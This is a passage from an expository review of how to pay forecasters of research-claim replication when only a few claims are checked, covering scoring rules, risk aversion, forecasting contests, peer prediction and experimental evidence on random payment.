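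Lenders and insurers have a related problem, which economists call costly state verification, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's model, only the owner of an asset knows what it has yielded unless someone pays to verify it. This offers one explanation for simple debt contracts, since a lender who receives the agreed sum has nothing to verify. Later work on taxes and insurance found that, in very general circumstances, it is best to audit some reports at random and reward people whose audited reports are true.

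Paying forecasters only on checked claims is a reward of this kind, but a replication reveals much less than a tax audit, which can show that a taxpayer lied about income. If a forecaster said 0.7 and the replication fails, that doesn't show the forecaster was lying or careless, because 30% of such claims should fail. If a check could reveal whether the forecaster had done the reading, a bonus of *c*/*q*, or $250, would be enough. The required payment rises to $5,000 because the organisers see only a single outcome, and careful reading makes it only slightly easier to predict.

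### How risk aversion distorts reports

Large payments add to the cost and can also lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Liu and Saona consider a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.75 probability and is paid $100 × (1 − Brier score). Reporting 0.75 pays $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays $75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious forecaster will report 0.5.

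A low check probability doesn't cause this distortion directly, because it scales down the value of every report equally. The distortion comes from the larger payments that organisers need when checks are rare. Liu and Saona model caution with the utility function −*e*^(−θ*z*), where *z* is the payment and a higher θ means a stronger dislike of risk. In their model, multiplying the range of payments by fifty has the same effect on reports as multiplying θ by fifty. Under the Brier payment, someone who believes *p* does best with the report *r* that satisfies

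ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) + θ*B*(2*r* − 1) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The extra term pulls every report towards 0.5. Here is how far it pulls if θ is 0.0002 per dollar, which describes a person who would accept about $1,900 in place of a coin toss for $5,000. The payments are those that the effort condition requires when *c* is $5 and Δ is 0.05:

| Check probability | *B* | Report if the forecaster believes 0.7 | Report if the forecaster believes 0.9 |
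|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | $500 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | $5,000 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.002 | $50,000 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

This forecaster also has less reason to study. At a check probability of 0.02 and a *B* of $5,000, the reading is worth about $1.65 to this person, compared with $5 to someone indifferent to risk. Raising *B* never brings that value up to $2, because a careless forecaster already receives three quarters of *B* after a check, and each further dollar matters less.

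Liu and Saona derive payment formulas that correct for θ, but organisers would need to know each forecaster's θ to use them. People differ in θ, and few could state their own. Liu and Saona also prove that no formula with fixed payments for each outcome can work at every degree of risk aversion and reveal more than which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

### Paying in lottery tickets

The standard remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, with the forecaster's score setting the probability of winning. After a check, someone who reported 0.7 has a 91% chance of the prize if the claim holds up and a 51% chance if it fails. If the forecaster believes 0.7, the overall chance is 79%, compared with 75% for a report of 0.5. Because forecasters can only win the prize or not, cautious and risk-seeking forecasters both want the highest possible chance of winning, which they get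 by reporting what they believe.

Healy, in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, traces the idea to work by Leonard Savage and Cedric Smith in the 1950s and 1960s. In 2013, the economists Hossain and Okui developed it into what experimenters call the binarized scoring rule.

The method assumes that people combine uncertain beliefs with stated odds as probability theory prescribes. For example, a forecaster who is 70% sure of facing a 91% chance and 30% sure of facing a 51% chance has to treat the two together as a 79% chance. Healy describes the experimental evidence for this assumption as mostly negative, with scoring rules as an exception.

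Healy favours a version that needs a weaker assumption. The forecaster sees a hundred rows, each offering a choice between "$8 if the claim holds up" and "$8 with a *k*% chance", where *k* runs from 1 to 100. A report of 70% means taking the bet on the claim up to row 70 and the stated odds after that. The organisers draw one row and carry out that choice. A false report can only give the forecaster the less attractive option in some rows, so the forecaster doesn't have to combine probabilities. If the forecaster took the stated odds in the drawn row, the organisers can settle the payment without checking the claim.

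Lottery tickets encourage effort less than they encourage honesty. With a $5,000 prize and a check probability of 0.02, the cautious forecaster described above would value the reading at about $3.20, which is nearly twice its value under cash payments but still less than the $5 it costs.

All the tickets must also be for a single prize. If each checked claim had its own prize, a forecaster could win none, one or several, and risk aversion would matter again. The organisers can avoid this by drawing one claim to determine the prize. But with 3,000 claims, the prize would have to be $300,000 per forecaster to make $5 of study worthwhile on each claim, even for a forecaster indifferent to risk.

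### Prizes for first place

Many projects can't afford large payments to everyone and offer a prize to the most accurate forecaster instead. This removes the incentive to report honestly, because forecasters now want the best chance of beating the others, and aiming for a high average score may not give them that. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first person gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which that person thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting something above 90%, the first person would win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

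Competitors exploit this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The temptation to exaggerate is strongest when few claims are checked. Suppose 20 forecasters compete for one prize, and all believe, correctly, that each claim has a 70% chance of holding up. If everyone reports 0.7, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 5% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 0.8 on every claim, that person's Brier score is better by 0.05 on each claim that holds up and worse by 0.15 on each that fails, so they win outright if more than three quarters of the checked claims hold up.

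| Claims checked | Chance of first place if honest | Chance of first place after reporting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 10 | 5% | 38% |
| 60 | 5% | 17% |
| 300 | 5% | 2% |

With 300 independent checks, luck averages out and exaggeration no longer helps a forecaster win. With the 60 checks in the earlier example, exaggeration more than triples the chance of winning, even though it makes every forecast worse. Checking only a random few claims therefore preserves the incentive to be honest when organisers pay everyone by score, but strengthens the incentive to exaggerate when they reward only the leader.

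### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. The repair is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition (ELF), each of *n* forecasters starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with their score relative to the others. Forecaster *i* wins with probability

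1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*S*ᵢ − average score of the others),

where *S*ᵢ is a proper score between 0 and 1. These probabilities always add up to 1. Nobody can influence the other forecasters' scores, so the only way to improve one's chances is to raise one's own expected score, and honest reporting does that best. In the two-person example, honesty gives the forecaster who believes 80% about a 50.5% chance of winning by their own estimate, and exaggerating to 95% lowers it to 49.4%.

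When there are many claims, ELF averages these probabilities over all of them, which is equivalent to drawing one claim at random and holding the lottery on that claim alone. The organisers could therefore collect forecasts on 3,000 claims, check a single one and still give every forecaster a reason to be honest about all of them. This incentive holds even if the claims are related, and it doesn't depend on forecasters' attitudes to risk, since each either wins the prize or doesn't. More accurate forecasters are also more likely to win.

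However, better forecasters are only slightly more likely to win. In a contest with *n* forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so in a contest of 20 even a perfect forecaster wins at most one time in ten. If reading improves a forecaster's expected score by 0.05 on every claim, it raises their chance of winning from 5% to 5.25%. To get each of 20 people to put $5 of work into each of 100 claims, the organisers have to offer a prize of $200,000, which is twenty times the value of their combined work. That ratio is 1/Δ, the same as in the effort condition, so the contest doesn't reduce the payment needed.

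A variant called I-ELF picks the best forecaster more reliably. It runs a separate lottery on each claim and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent claims grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. But with 60 checks and 20 forecasters, the reader in this example would expect to win 3.15 lotteries and an average competitor about 3, so luck would still largely determine the prize. I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters think that learning about one claim tells them nothing about the others. Research claims that rely on the same questionable method don't meet this condition.

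### Forecasters with something to gain

So far, forecasters have cared only about what the organisers pay them. An author may also gain from a high rating of their own claim, for example through a grant or a promotion. Since the expected Brier score worsens by the square of any misstatement, overstating a claim by *d* costs its author *qBd*² on average. If the author gains *G* times *d* from the higher rating, the most profitable exaggeration is

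*d* = *G*/(2*qB*),

up to the point where the report reaches 1.

The expected cost of a lie depends on *qB*, the check probability multiplied by *B*. At a *B* of $5,000 and a check probability of 0.02, an author who gains 40 cents for each percentage point (a *G* of $40) will add 20 points to an honest forecast. One who gains $1 per point will add 50, raising a forecast of 50% to 100%, at an expected cost of $25. If the organisers leave *B* at $10, the same lie has an expected cost of 5 cents. Dividing payments by the check probability prevents rare checks from making lies cheaper, but a job or a grant can be worth far more than any scoring payment discussed here.

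Organisers can reduce what an author stands to gain from a false forecast by averaging it with others or leaving it out. In an equal-weight average of 20 forecasts, a false one moves the rating by only a twentieth as much as it would alone. When organisers must rely on authors' reports, their problem resembles the one in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), where everyone wants as much of some good as possible and the person who distributes it can audit only a few of them. The best scheme in that model aims random audits at particular reports and also departs from the ideal allocation to keep people honest. For research ratings, this suggests checking high self-ratings more often and not accepting them at face value.

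In a prediction market, other traders can undo the manipulation if they expect to profit enough from doing so. With the market maker described earlier and *b* set to 100, an author who pushes the price of a coin-toss claim from 50% to 90% expects to lose about $51 if the claim is certain to be checked, and a trader who pushes it back expects to gain the same amount. With a check probability of 0.02 and ordinary pay, both figures fall to about $1, so the false price is cheap to create and few traders will bother to correct it.

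## Theory: scoring unchecked claims against other forecasters

Peer prediction, which scores forecasters only against one another, avoids most of the problems of rare checks. Organisers can pay on all 3,000 claims as soon as forecasting closes. They need no verification budget and don't have to multiply any payment by fifty. A forecaster's luck also averages out over thousands of small payments. The drawback is that pay no longer depends on whether a claim holds up.

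### Paying for agreement

The simplest method pays two people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players earned points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Likewise, a forecaster who finds a flaw that others will miss is more likely to be paid for not reporting it.

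Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a more careful version in 2005, which pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. Suppose that half of all claims hold up, and that people who read a paper judge it correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. If one reader thinks a claim will hold up, another will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The organisers therefore treat the report "holds up" as a forecast of 0.68 that a randomly chosen peer will also report "holds up", and the report "fails" as a forecast of 0.32 that the peer will report "holds up". They pay $10 × (1 − Brier score) on that forecast.

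A reader who thinks the claim will hold up, and expects the others to be honest, earns $7.82 on average by saying so and $6.53 by saying the opposite. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. But there is another equilibrium, in which everyone reports "holds up" for every claim without reading anything. Each person then earns $8.98, which is more than honesty pays, and anyone who reports otherwise earns $5.38.

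Smaller groups can profit from collusion too, although their agreements may be fragile. In an example in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), a group gains on average by agreeing on false reports before seeing any evidence, but once its members see their evidence, the plan no longer benefits all of them.

Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction with online workers in 2014. Lehmann writes that the workers soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, and that a comparison group on flat pay was more honest. The experiment made cheating easy, because workers played many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would pay. It also favoured flat pay, because an honest report took no effort.

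Later designs pay only for agreement beyond what people's overall habits would produce by chance. If two readers agree on 68% of claims and would agree on 50% by chance, their pay is proportional to the 18-point difference. Readers who always report "holds up" earn nothing, because their habits alone would make them agree every time. But the theory usually assumes that people's impressions are as simple as the reports they can give. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) let impressions vary continuously while reports stayed yes-or-no. They found that most equilibria of several well-known designs disappeared, and used this result to build a more robust design.

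### Correcting for a surrogate's errors

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, offer the strongest alternative to checking. Their method replaces the result of a check with a surrogate, such as another forecaster's yes-or-no judgement, and adjusts the payment for the surrogate's errors. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the surrogate is 0 when the claim would hold up, and *e*₀ the chance that it is 1 when the claim would fail. If *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) are the ordinary payments for a forecast *p* when the claim holds up and when it fails, the surrogate payments are

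surrogate = 1: [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

surrogate = 0: [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

Take the $10 Brier payment with *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₀ = 0.3. A forecast of 0.7 would ordinarily earn $9.10 if the claim holds up and $5.10 if it fails. The surrogate payments are (0.7 × $9.10 − 0.2 × $5.10)/0.5 = $10.70 and (0.8 × $5.10 − 0.3 × $9.10)/0.5 = $2.70. If the claim would hold up, the surrogate is 1 with probability 0.8, so the forecaster expects 0.8 × $10.70 + 0.2 × $2.70 = $9.10. If it would fail, the forecaster expects 0.3 × $10.70 + 0.7 × $2.70 = $5.10. Both equal the ordinary payment, and the same is true of any other forecast:

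| Report | Pay if surrogate = 1 | Pay if surrogate = 0 | Average pay if the claim would hold up | Average pay if it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.7 | $10.70 | $2.70 | $9.10 | $5.10 |
| 0.9 | $13.10 | −$2.90 | $9.90 | $1.90 |

On average, forecasters therefore have the same incentives as if the organisers checked every claim. In the earlier example of a paper that costs $5 to read, the top ordinary payment can be $100 per claim instead of the $5,000 needed when each claim has a 2% chance of being checked.

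The correction makes payments more variable because it multiplies the gap between the two possible payments by 1/(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁), which is 2 here but would be 10 if the error rates added up to 0.9. If they add up to 1, the surrogate carries no information and the formula divides by zero. Payments can also be negative, as the table shows, so organisers who can't charge forecasters would have to add a fixed sum to each payment.

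### Learning the error rates from the crowd

Organisers don't know the error rates in advance, but Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from how often forecasters agree. For probability forecasts, the method first turns each one into a yes or no at random, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" 70% of the time. If a share π of the claims would hold up, then

- one random forecaster says "yes" with probability π(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − π)*e*₀;
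- two both say "yes" to the same claim with probability π(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − π)*e*₀²;
- three all say "yes" with probability π(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − π)*e*₀³.

With π = 0.6 and the error rates above, these come to 60%, 42% and 31.8%. Forecasters who said "yes" at random 60% of the time would produce 60%, 36% and 21.6%, so the extra agreement reflects how much the actual forecasters know. The organisers observe the three percentages and solve for the three unknowns.

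The equations have two solutions. In one, 60% of the claims would hold up, and forecasters say "yes" to 80% of those and 30% of the others. In the other, 40% would hold up, and forecasters say "yes" to 30% of those and 80% of the others. Both solutions produce identical reports, so the organisers also need to know whether more than half of the claims would hold up. If they get this wrong, a forecaster who believes a claim has a 0.7 chance of holding up does best to report 0.3. This is hard to determine in replication research, since 49% of the findings in the four pooled market projects replicated. Organisers could instead assume that forecasters are right more often than wrong, but they can't confirm that from the reports either.

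The method also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth about a claim is fixed, and that each forecaster's error rates and reporting strategy are the same for every claim. There must also be enough claims and forecasters to estimate the error rates accurately. Under these conditions, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, provided the others' reports carry some information. If everyone gives the same answer to every claim, the method pays nothing.

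Liu and Chen tried the method on seven sets of human judgements with known answers. The surrogate Brier scores were close to the true ones, with mean squared errors between 0.002 and 0.02. But the estimated error rates were too low in several sets. On general-knowledge questions, the true error rates added up to 0.94, so the answers were little better than guesses, but the estimated total was 0.66. For skin lesions, the true total was 0.72 and the estimate 0.42. Shared mistakes would have this effect, because the method counts all extra agreement as accuracy.

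*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project of that name used surrogate scores to award monthly prizes long before any replication results arrived.

### Why peer payments can increase the number of checks

Gao and colleagues found that checking a few claims and using peer prediction for the rest can require more checks than spot-checking alone. In their model, each person can either put effort into studying an item or glance at a superficial feature, which takes no effort. Students grading an essay, for example, can see its length and formatting at once. Everyone sees the same feature, and in the main model it is unrelated to quality.

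Suppose readers are right 80% of the time, the superficial feature is right half the time, and reading costs 60 cents. The organisers pay $10 on a checked claim if the report matches the result, and a flat amount on every other claim. Reading raises expected pay on a checked claim from $5 to $8. If the organisers check a fraction *q* of claims, reading therefore adds 3*q* dollars per claim on average, which covers its cost when *q* is at least 20%.

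Now suppose they replace the flat payment with $10 for matching a peer. Two people who both read will agree 68% of the time and earn $6.80 on average, while two who both follow the superficial feature always agree and earn $10. For everyone to be better off when all of them read, checks must make up for this loss as well as the cost of reading:

3*q* − 3.20(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.60,

which requires checks on about 61% of claims. The organisers could instead check so often that a single forecaster would read even while everyone else followed the superficial feature, but that takes 70%. With flat pay on unchecked claims, each forecaster can ignore what the others do, and reading is the best choice at 20%.

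Gao and colleagues proved that spot-checking alone never needs more checks than combining spot checks with a peer rule. The proof covers every peer rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of people's information. They also showed that no such rule, used without checks, can guarantee that honest reading is the equilibrium everyone prefers, because the rule can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about formatting.

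The result depends on requiring that everyone prefer the honest equilibrium to all others. In the example, honest reading is an equilibrium even without checks, because someone who expects the others to read earns $6.80 by reading and $5 by not reading. If organisers could rely on forecasters to expect honesty from one another, peer payments would reduce the number of checks needed. The model also treats payments as free, like marks or points, and includes only the cost of checking.

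For research claims, the superficial features include the p-value, the sample size and the journal. Unlike those in the model, some of these features are informative, as the success of the simple p-value rule showed. But if forecasters coordinated on such a rule, peer payments would give them little reason to look for anything else.

### How many checks is a peer rule worth?

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures a peer rule by the share of tasks organisers would have to check to motivate people equally well. A rule with a spot check equivalence of 0.5 gets people to put in a given level of effort for the same total pay as checking half the tasks would.

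In one simulation, 50 workers each answered 50 out of 500 questions with four possible answers. The workers' accuracy was taken from a real labelling project, and their pay depended on how many other workers they outscored. At an effort level of 0.6 (from 0 to 1), paying for matching answers was worth more than checking 60% of the tasks. More elaborate rules, based on the statistical dependence between two people's answers, were worth slightly less than checking 50%. Either would be a large gain for organisers who can check 2% of claims.

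The peer rules did much worse when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on other workers' noisy answers. The elaborate rules improved as workers answered more questions, while simple matching did not. One rule with especially strong theoretical guarantees performed poorly because its scores were very noisy.

Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the conflict with the earlier result. Gao and colleagues add up separate payments for each task, whereas the simulation uses a tournament, which can motivate effort for less money. Gao and colleagues also hold the payment for a checked task fixed, although organisers can check fewer tasks if they raise it. Finally, they assume that people who make no effort all see the same superficial feature.

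The third difference matters most for research claims. In the simulation, workers always report honestly, and those who make no effort answer at random, so they rarely agree. It isn't surprising, then, that simple matching did so well, even though it is the easiest rule to exploit by coordinating. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that signals that take little effort to observe could still be a very strong objection to peer prediction. They give the example of people rating a language model's answers, who can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true. One proposed remedy pays careful raters for also predicting what careless raters will report.

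### Settling on a later forecast

In a self-resolving market, the reference is a later forecaster who has seen everyone else's forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people forecast one after another, with a small fixed chance that the market ends after each forecast. The organisers treat the final forecast as the outcome and pay earlier forecasters for moving the forecast towards it, while the last few receive a flat fee. With *b* set to 100, someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns about $17 if the final one is 0.8. An honest forecaster who expects later ones to be honest and better informed has no reason to expect the final forecast to be higher or lower than their own. The flat fee removes the incentive to mislead someone who will forecast soon afterwards. If everyone repeats the same forecast,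 nobody earns anything. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and have independent information given the truth, and it leaves out the cost of gathering that information. Lehmann objects that a similar proposal, which pays traders the closing price, would create a bubble with no underlying value. One replication project settled its markets at the final prices because the replications took too long, but its traders had expected real results when they traded.

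### What experiments have found

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer mechanisms and found the evidence for them sparse and mostly weak. Many studies told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without ever explaining the payment rule. Telling people this makes them more honest, but we can learn little from that about the rule itself.

A 2025 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, did explain the payments in full. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the correct one. Before guessing, they could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the correct box. People betting on the true answer did the most tasks, people betting on their peers' answers did fewer, and people on flat pay did the fewest. In a separate study, a very similar market made people no more truthful than flat pay did.

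Scoring forecasters against a group works better when the group forecasts well. Karger and colleagues assigned 1,284 people to flat pay, pay based on the true outcomes, or pay for matching a panel of forecasters with strong track records. People paid to match the panel were almost as accurate as those paid by outcomes. But the panel's pay also depended on the true outcomes, so the experiment didn't test a group that is never compared with the truth. In a 2025 study of unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a proxy for the truth improved accuracy as much as the Brier score did.

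*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, using it to evaluate and train them without a stronger model as judge. It reports that the method resists deception. Its theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and it has only initial results on collusion.

### Errors that everyone shares

Forecasters can mislead organisers who compare them only with one another, even without colluding. Suppose they all judge whether a paper looks solid, which has little to do with whether its claim would replicate. If 60% of papers look solid, and forecasters recognise this with the error rates used above, the three agreement figures are again 60%, 42% and 31.8%. The surrogate method would then pay them for accurately judging how papers look. No rule based only on reports can avoid this, because identical reports lead to identical payments whatever the truth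 is.

Random checks can reveal the difference. In the four pooled market projects, the replications exposed the traders' shared optimism, which comparing the traders with one another would not have shown. Forecasters who learned from the same material, including AI systems, also risk sharing a bias.

A small chance of a check also rewards a forecaster who notices the shared mistake. Suppose a forecaster discovers a flaw in a popular method and now gives a claim a 10% chance of holding up, but expects 80% of the others to say "yes". Under the surrogate rule with the error rates above, the honest report of 10% earns $1.90 on average, and a report of 100% earns $10. With a 2% chance of a check and payments divided by that chance, reporting 10% earns $9.10 on average, and reporting 100% earns $1.

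## Experiments on paying for a random few answers

In theory, a 2% chance of a check multiplies every expected payment by 0.02. Economists have some evidence on whether people respond to small chances that way, because they often pay participants in experiments for one randomly drawn decision out of many, or pay only a random few participants. Both practices resemble a forecasting project that checks a few claims, although decisions in the experiments usually take seconds and a good forecast can take an hour.

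### Why economists pay for one decision

An example from Ohio State University illustrates the case for a random draw. A participant chooses between a left shoe and a piece of fruit, then between a right shoe and another piece of fruit. Someone who prefers fruit to a single shoe will pick both shoes if they can keep everything they choose. If the experimenter draws one choice at random and hands over only that item, the participant can't end up with the pair and does best to pick the fruit each time.

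Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove the general result in *Incentives in Experiments*, assuming only that people never choose a gamble when another is better for them however the draw turns out. A false answer to one of twenty questions gives the participant something worse if the experimenter draws that question and changes nothing otherwise, so it is best to answer every question honestly. The three also prove that, under this assumption alone, paying for one random decision is essentially the only method that ensures honest answers. Paying for every decision requires a further assumption, roughly that the items a person likes best individually also make up their favourite bundle.

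Forecasting projects usually pay on all the claims they check, so they need something like that further assumption. For instance, a cautious forecaster who doubts a popular method might overrate half the claims that depend on it so that their total payment varies less.

Even the weaker assumption can fail for people who merge all their decisions into a single gamble. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. If the experimenter pays for one decision in four, the certain $30 becomes a 25% chance of $30, and the 80% chance of $40 becomes a 20% chance. A participant who has these preferences and merges their decisions will then pick the gamble, although they would take the certain $30 if the decision were sure to count.

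### Do people treat each decision separately?

The usual test compares people who know which decision will count with people who face a random draw. Starmer and Sugden ran this test in 1991 with 40 people per group. Participants answered 22 questions about lotteries, the first 20 of which were hypothetical. For the last two, some participants knew which one they would be paid for, while others were paid for one chosen at random. By Healy's calculation, one comparison shows no clear difference (p = 0.356) and the other shows a borderline one (p = 0.043).

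Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden ran larger tests in 1998. In one, with 201 people, a decision had a one-in-three chance of counting, and people chose the same way whichever other decision came with it. In another, 202 people made 20 decisions each. Some knew that only their first decision would count, and some knew that only their second would. For the others, one of the 20 was drawn, so each decision had a 5% chance of counting. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly (p = 0.685 for the first decision and 0.120 for the second).

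Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2015) had participants choose between lotteries in five pairs under several payment methods, and found that the method affected how much risk people took. But the benchmark group saw only one pair, and seeing the other four can change a choice. Healy therefore argues that a proper test must show everyone the same decisions. Cox and colleagues later added a group that saw all five pairs and knew which one would count. When Healy compared that group's choices with the others task by task, the differences were not significant.

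*Separated decisions* (Brown and Healy, 2018) met this standard. Participants chose between a safe option and a risky one in each of 20 rows, with the risky option improving from row to row. Some knew that only row 14 would count, and the others faced a random draw from all 20 rows. Choices in row 14 differed between the two groups when all the rows appeared in one list, but not when each row appeared on its own screen in random order. Each group had 60 to 63 people.

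The list probably encouraged people to make a single decision about where to switch from the safe option to the risky one. Organisers of a forecasting project can avoid this by showing one claim at a time in random order. Answers would then probably look less consistent, as they did in the experiment. Brown and Healy conclude that people's preferences were inconsistent all along and that the list had hidden this.

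It seems to matter less whether experimenters pay for one decision or all of them. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2024), in *Pay all subjects or pay only some?*, review the comparisons and report that paying for one randomly drawn decision does not generally distort choices. Forecasters may therefore be little tempted in practice to hedge across 60 checked claims, at least if they answer one claim at a time.

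### Paying only some of the participants

At a check probability of 0.02, someone who forecasts all 3,000 claims can expect about 60 checks, while someone who forecasts only ten has an 18% chance that the organisers check any. The second forecaster's situation is closer to that of participants in experiments that pay only a few people. In such experiments, the most common chance of being paid is one in ten, according to *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024).

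Aydogan and colleagues compared 91 students who were certain to be paid for one decision with 91 who each had a 10% chance of being paid for one. The students stated how much they would accept in place of a €20 bet on the colour of a ball. For an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, the average was €8.48 with certain payment and €8.85 with a 10% chance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four other types of urn gave similar results. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

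Most studies of generosity find that people behave similarly whether everyone is paid or only a random few. Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2018), in *Shall we pay all?*, used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. They found a very similar pattern of giving whether they paid everyone or one person in ten. Sefton (1992), however, found that people were more generous when only a quarter were paid, perhaps because giving money away costs them less when they probably won't receive it anyway.

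The evidence on risk-taking is more mixed. Berlin and colleagues (2024) saw no difference between paying everyone, half of participants and a tenth of them. Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2007) also found none, but they compared only 26 people who had a one-in-ten chance of payment with 51 who were sure of it. Baltussen and colleagues (2012) found that a 10% chance of payment made people take more risks in a game modelled on *Deal or No Deal*. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found the same in simple lottery choices, although each of their participants went through several payment methods, which could have affected one another. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden found the opposite effect in another 1998 experiment. The effect that Baltussen and colleagues found would do forecasts little harm, because less cautious forecasters would shade their reports less towards 50%.

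### Chances of 1% and below

Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024), in *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, tested a 1% chance of real payment, which is as low as any that a large forecasting project is likely to use. They asked consumers to bid for a steak, which they shipped to people whose bids succeeded. Bids were statistically indistinguishable whether the purchase was certain to be real or had a 10% or 1% chance of being real. People who knew that the purchase was purely hypothetical bid more, which shows that real payment changed behaviour in this task and that a 1% chance of it was enough.

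*Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* tested payment chances as low as 0.2%, or one in 500. The 2,575 participants each received a card worth $1 or $3 and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it back. A random offer then determined whether they sold, so the best answer was the value of the card. Only 15.5% of answers were exactly right, and the average error was about half the card's value. Errors were about the same at payment chances of 100%, 50%, 1% and 0.2%, and when the payments were hypothetical. Paying for all six decisions instead of one made no difference either.

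That result is weak evidence that rare payment works, because guaranteed payment didn't improve the answers either. Mistakes also cost little, as small mistakes do under the Brier score. Asking $1.50 for a $1 card, when offers can be anywhere up to $4, costs about 3 cents on average, and less if the decision probably won't count.

In *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2016) examined whether people respond more to the size of a payment or to the chance of receiving it. Participants made ten lottery choices, a task in which people are known to become more cautious as the stakes rise. Their caution therefore indicates how seriously they take the stakes. In the laboratory, 60 people had a one-in-fifteen chance of a payment worth about €120, and another 60 had a one-in-three chance of about €24. Both groups cost the experimenters an average of €8 per person.

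Among full-time students, who made up about three quarters of each group, the large, unlikely payment led to about 0.9 more safe choices out of ten. Across all participants, the difference was about half that and not statistically significant. If people respond more to the size of a payment than to its chance, dividing payments by the check probability would motivate forecasters more than guaranteed payments with the same expected value. But about 45 students per group is a small sample for drawing that conclusion.

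March and colleagues also ran the €120 version online with 3,582 people and paid five of them, or 0.14%, at an average cost of 17 cents per participant. Participants knew that five people would be paid but not how many were taking part. Full-time students online were still somewhat more cautious than those in the laboratory who had a one-in-three chance of €24. That difference was only marginally significant, and not significant once people with inconsistent answers were excluded. The estimated share of choices made entirely at random was 6.3% online and 1.4% in the laboratory. The online setting, and not only the low chance of payment, may explain this gap, because the two laboratory groups had similar error rates.

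| Experiment | Lowest chance of payment | Compared with certain payment | Compared with hypothetical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 20 decisions | 5% per decision | No significant difference | No such group |
| Brown and Healy | 5% per decision | Different in a list, similar on separate screens | No such group |
| Aydogan and colleagues | 10% per person | No significant difference | No such group |
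| Ahles and colleagues | 1% per person | No significant difference | Lower bids |
| *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* | 0.2% per person | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| March and colleagues, online | 0.14% per person, not announced | No such group | No such group |

A large forecasting project can afford to check perhaps 1% to 5% of its claims. The lowest chance of payment that experimenters have announced to participants was 0.2%, and the lowest at which payment demonstrably changed behaviour was 1%. These experiments used simple choices, and a person who already knows their preference loses nothing by stating it, however unlikely payment is. None of the experiments asked people to spend an hour reading a paper before answering, and the theory predicts that rare checks do the most damage in that kind of task.

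Higher pay does seem to increase effort. Healy cites a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth, which found that larger payments made people work harder and answer less erratically, although the most common answers stayed the same. To find out whether a 2% chance of $500 has the same effect as a guaranteed $10, organisers would have to vary the chance that a claim is checked and measure reading time and forecast accuracy.

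### Explaining the payment rule

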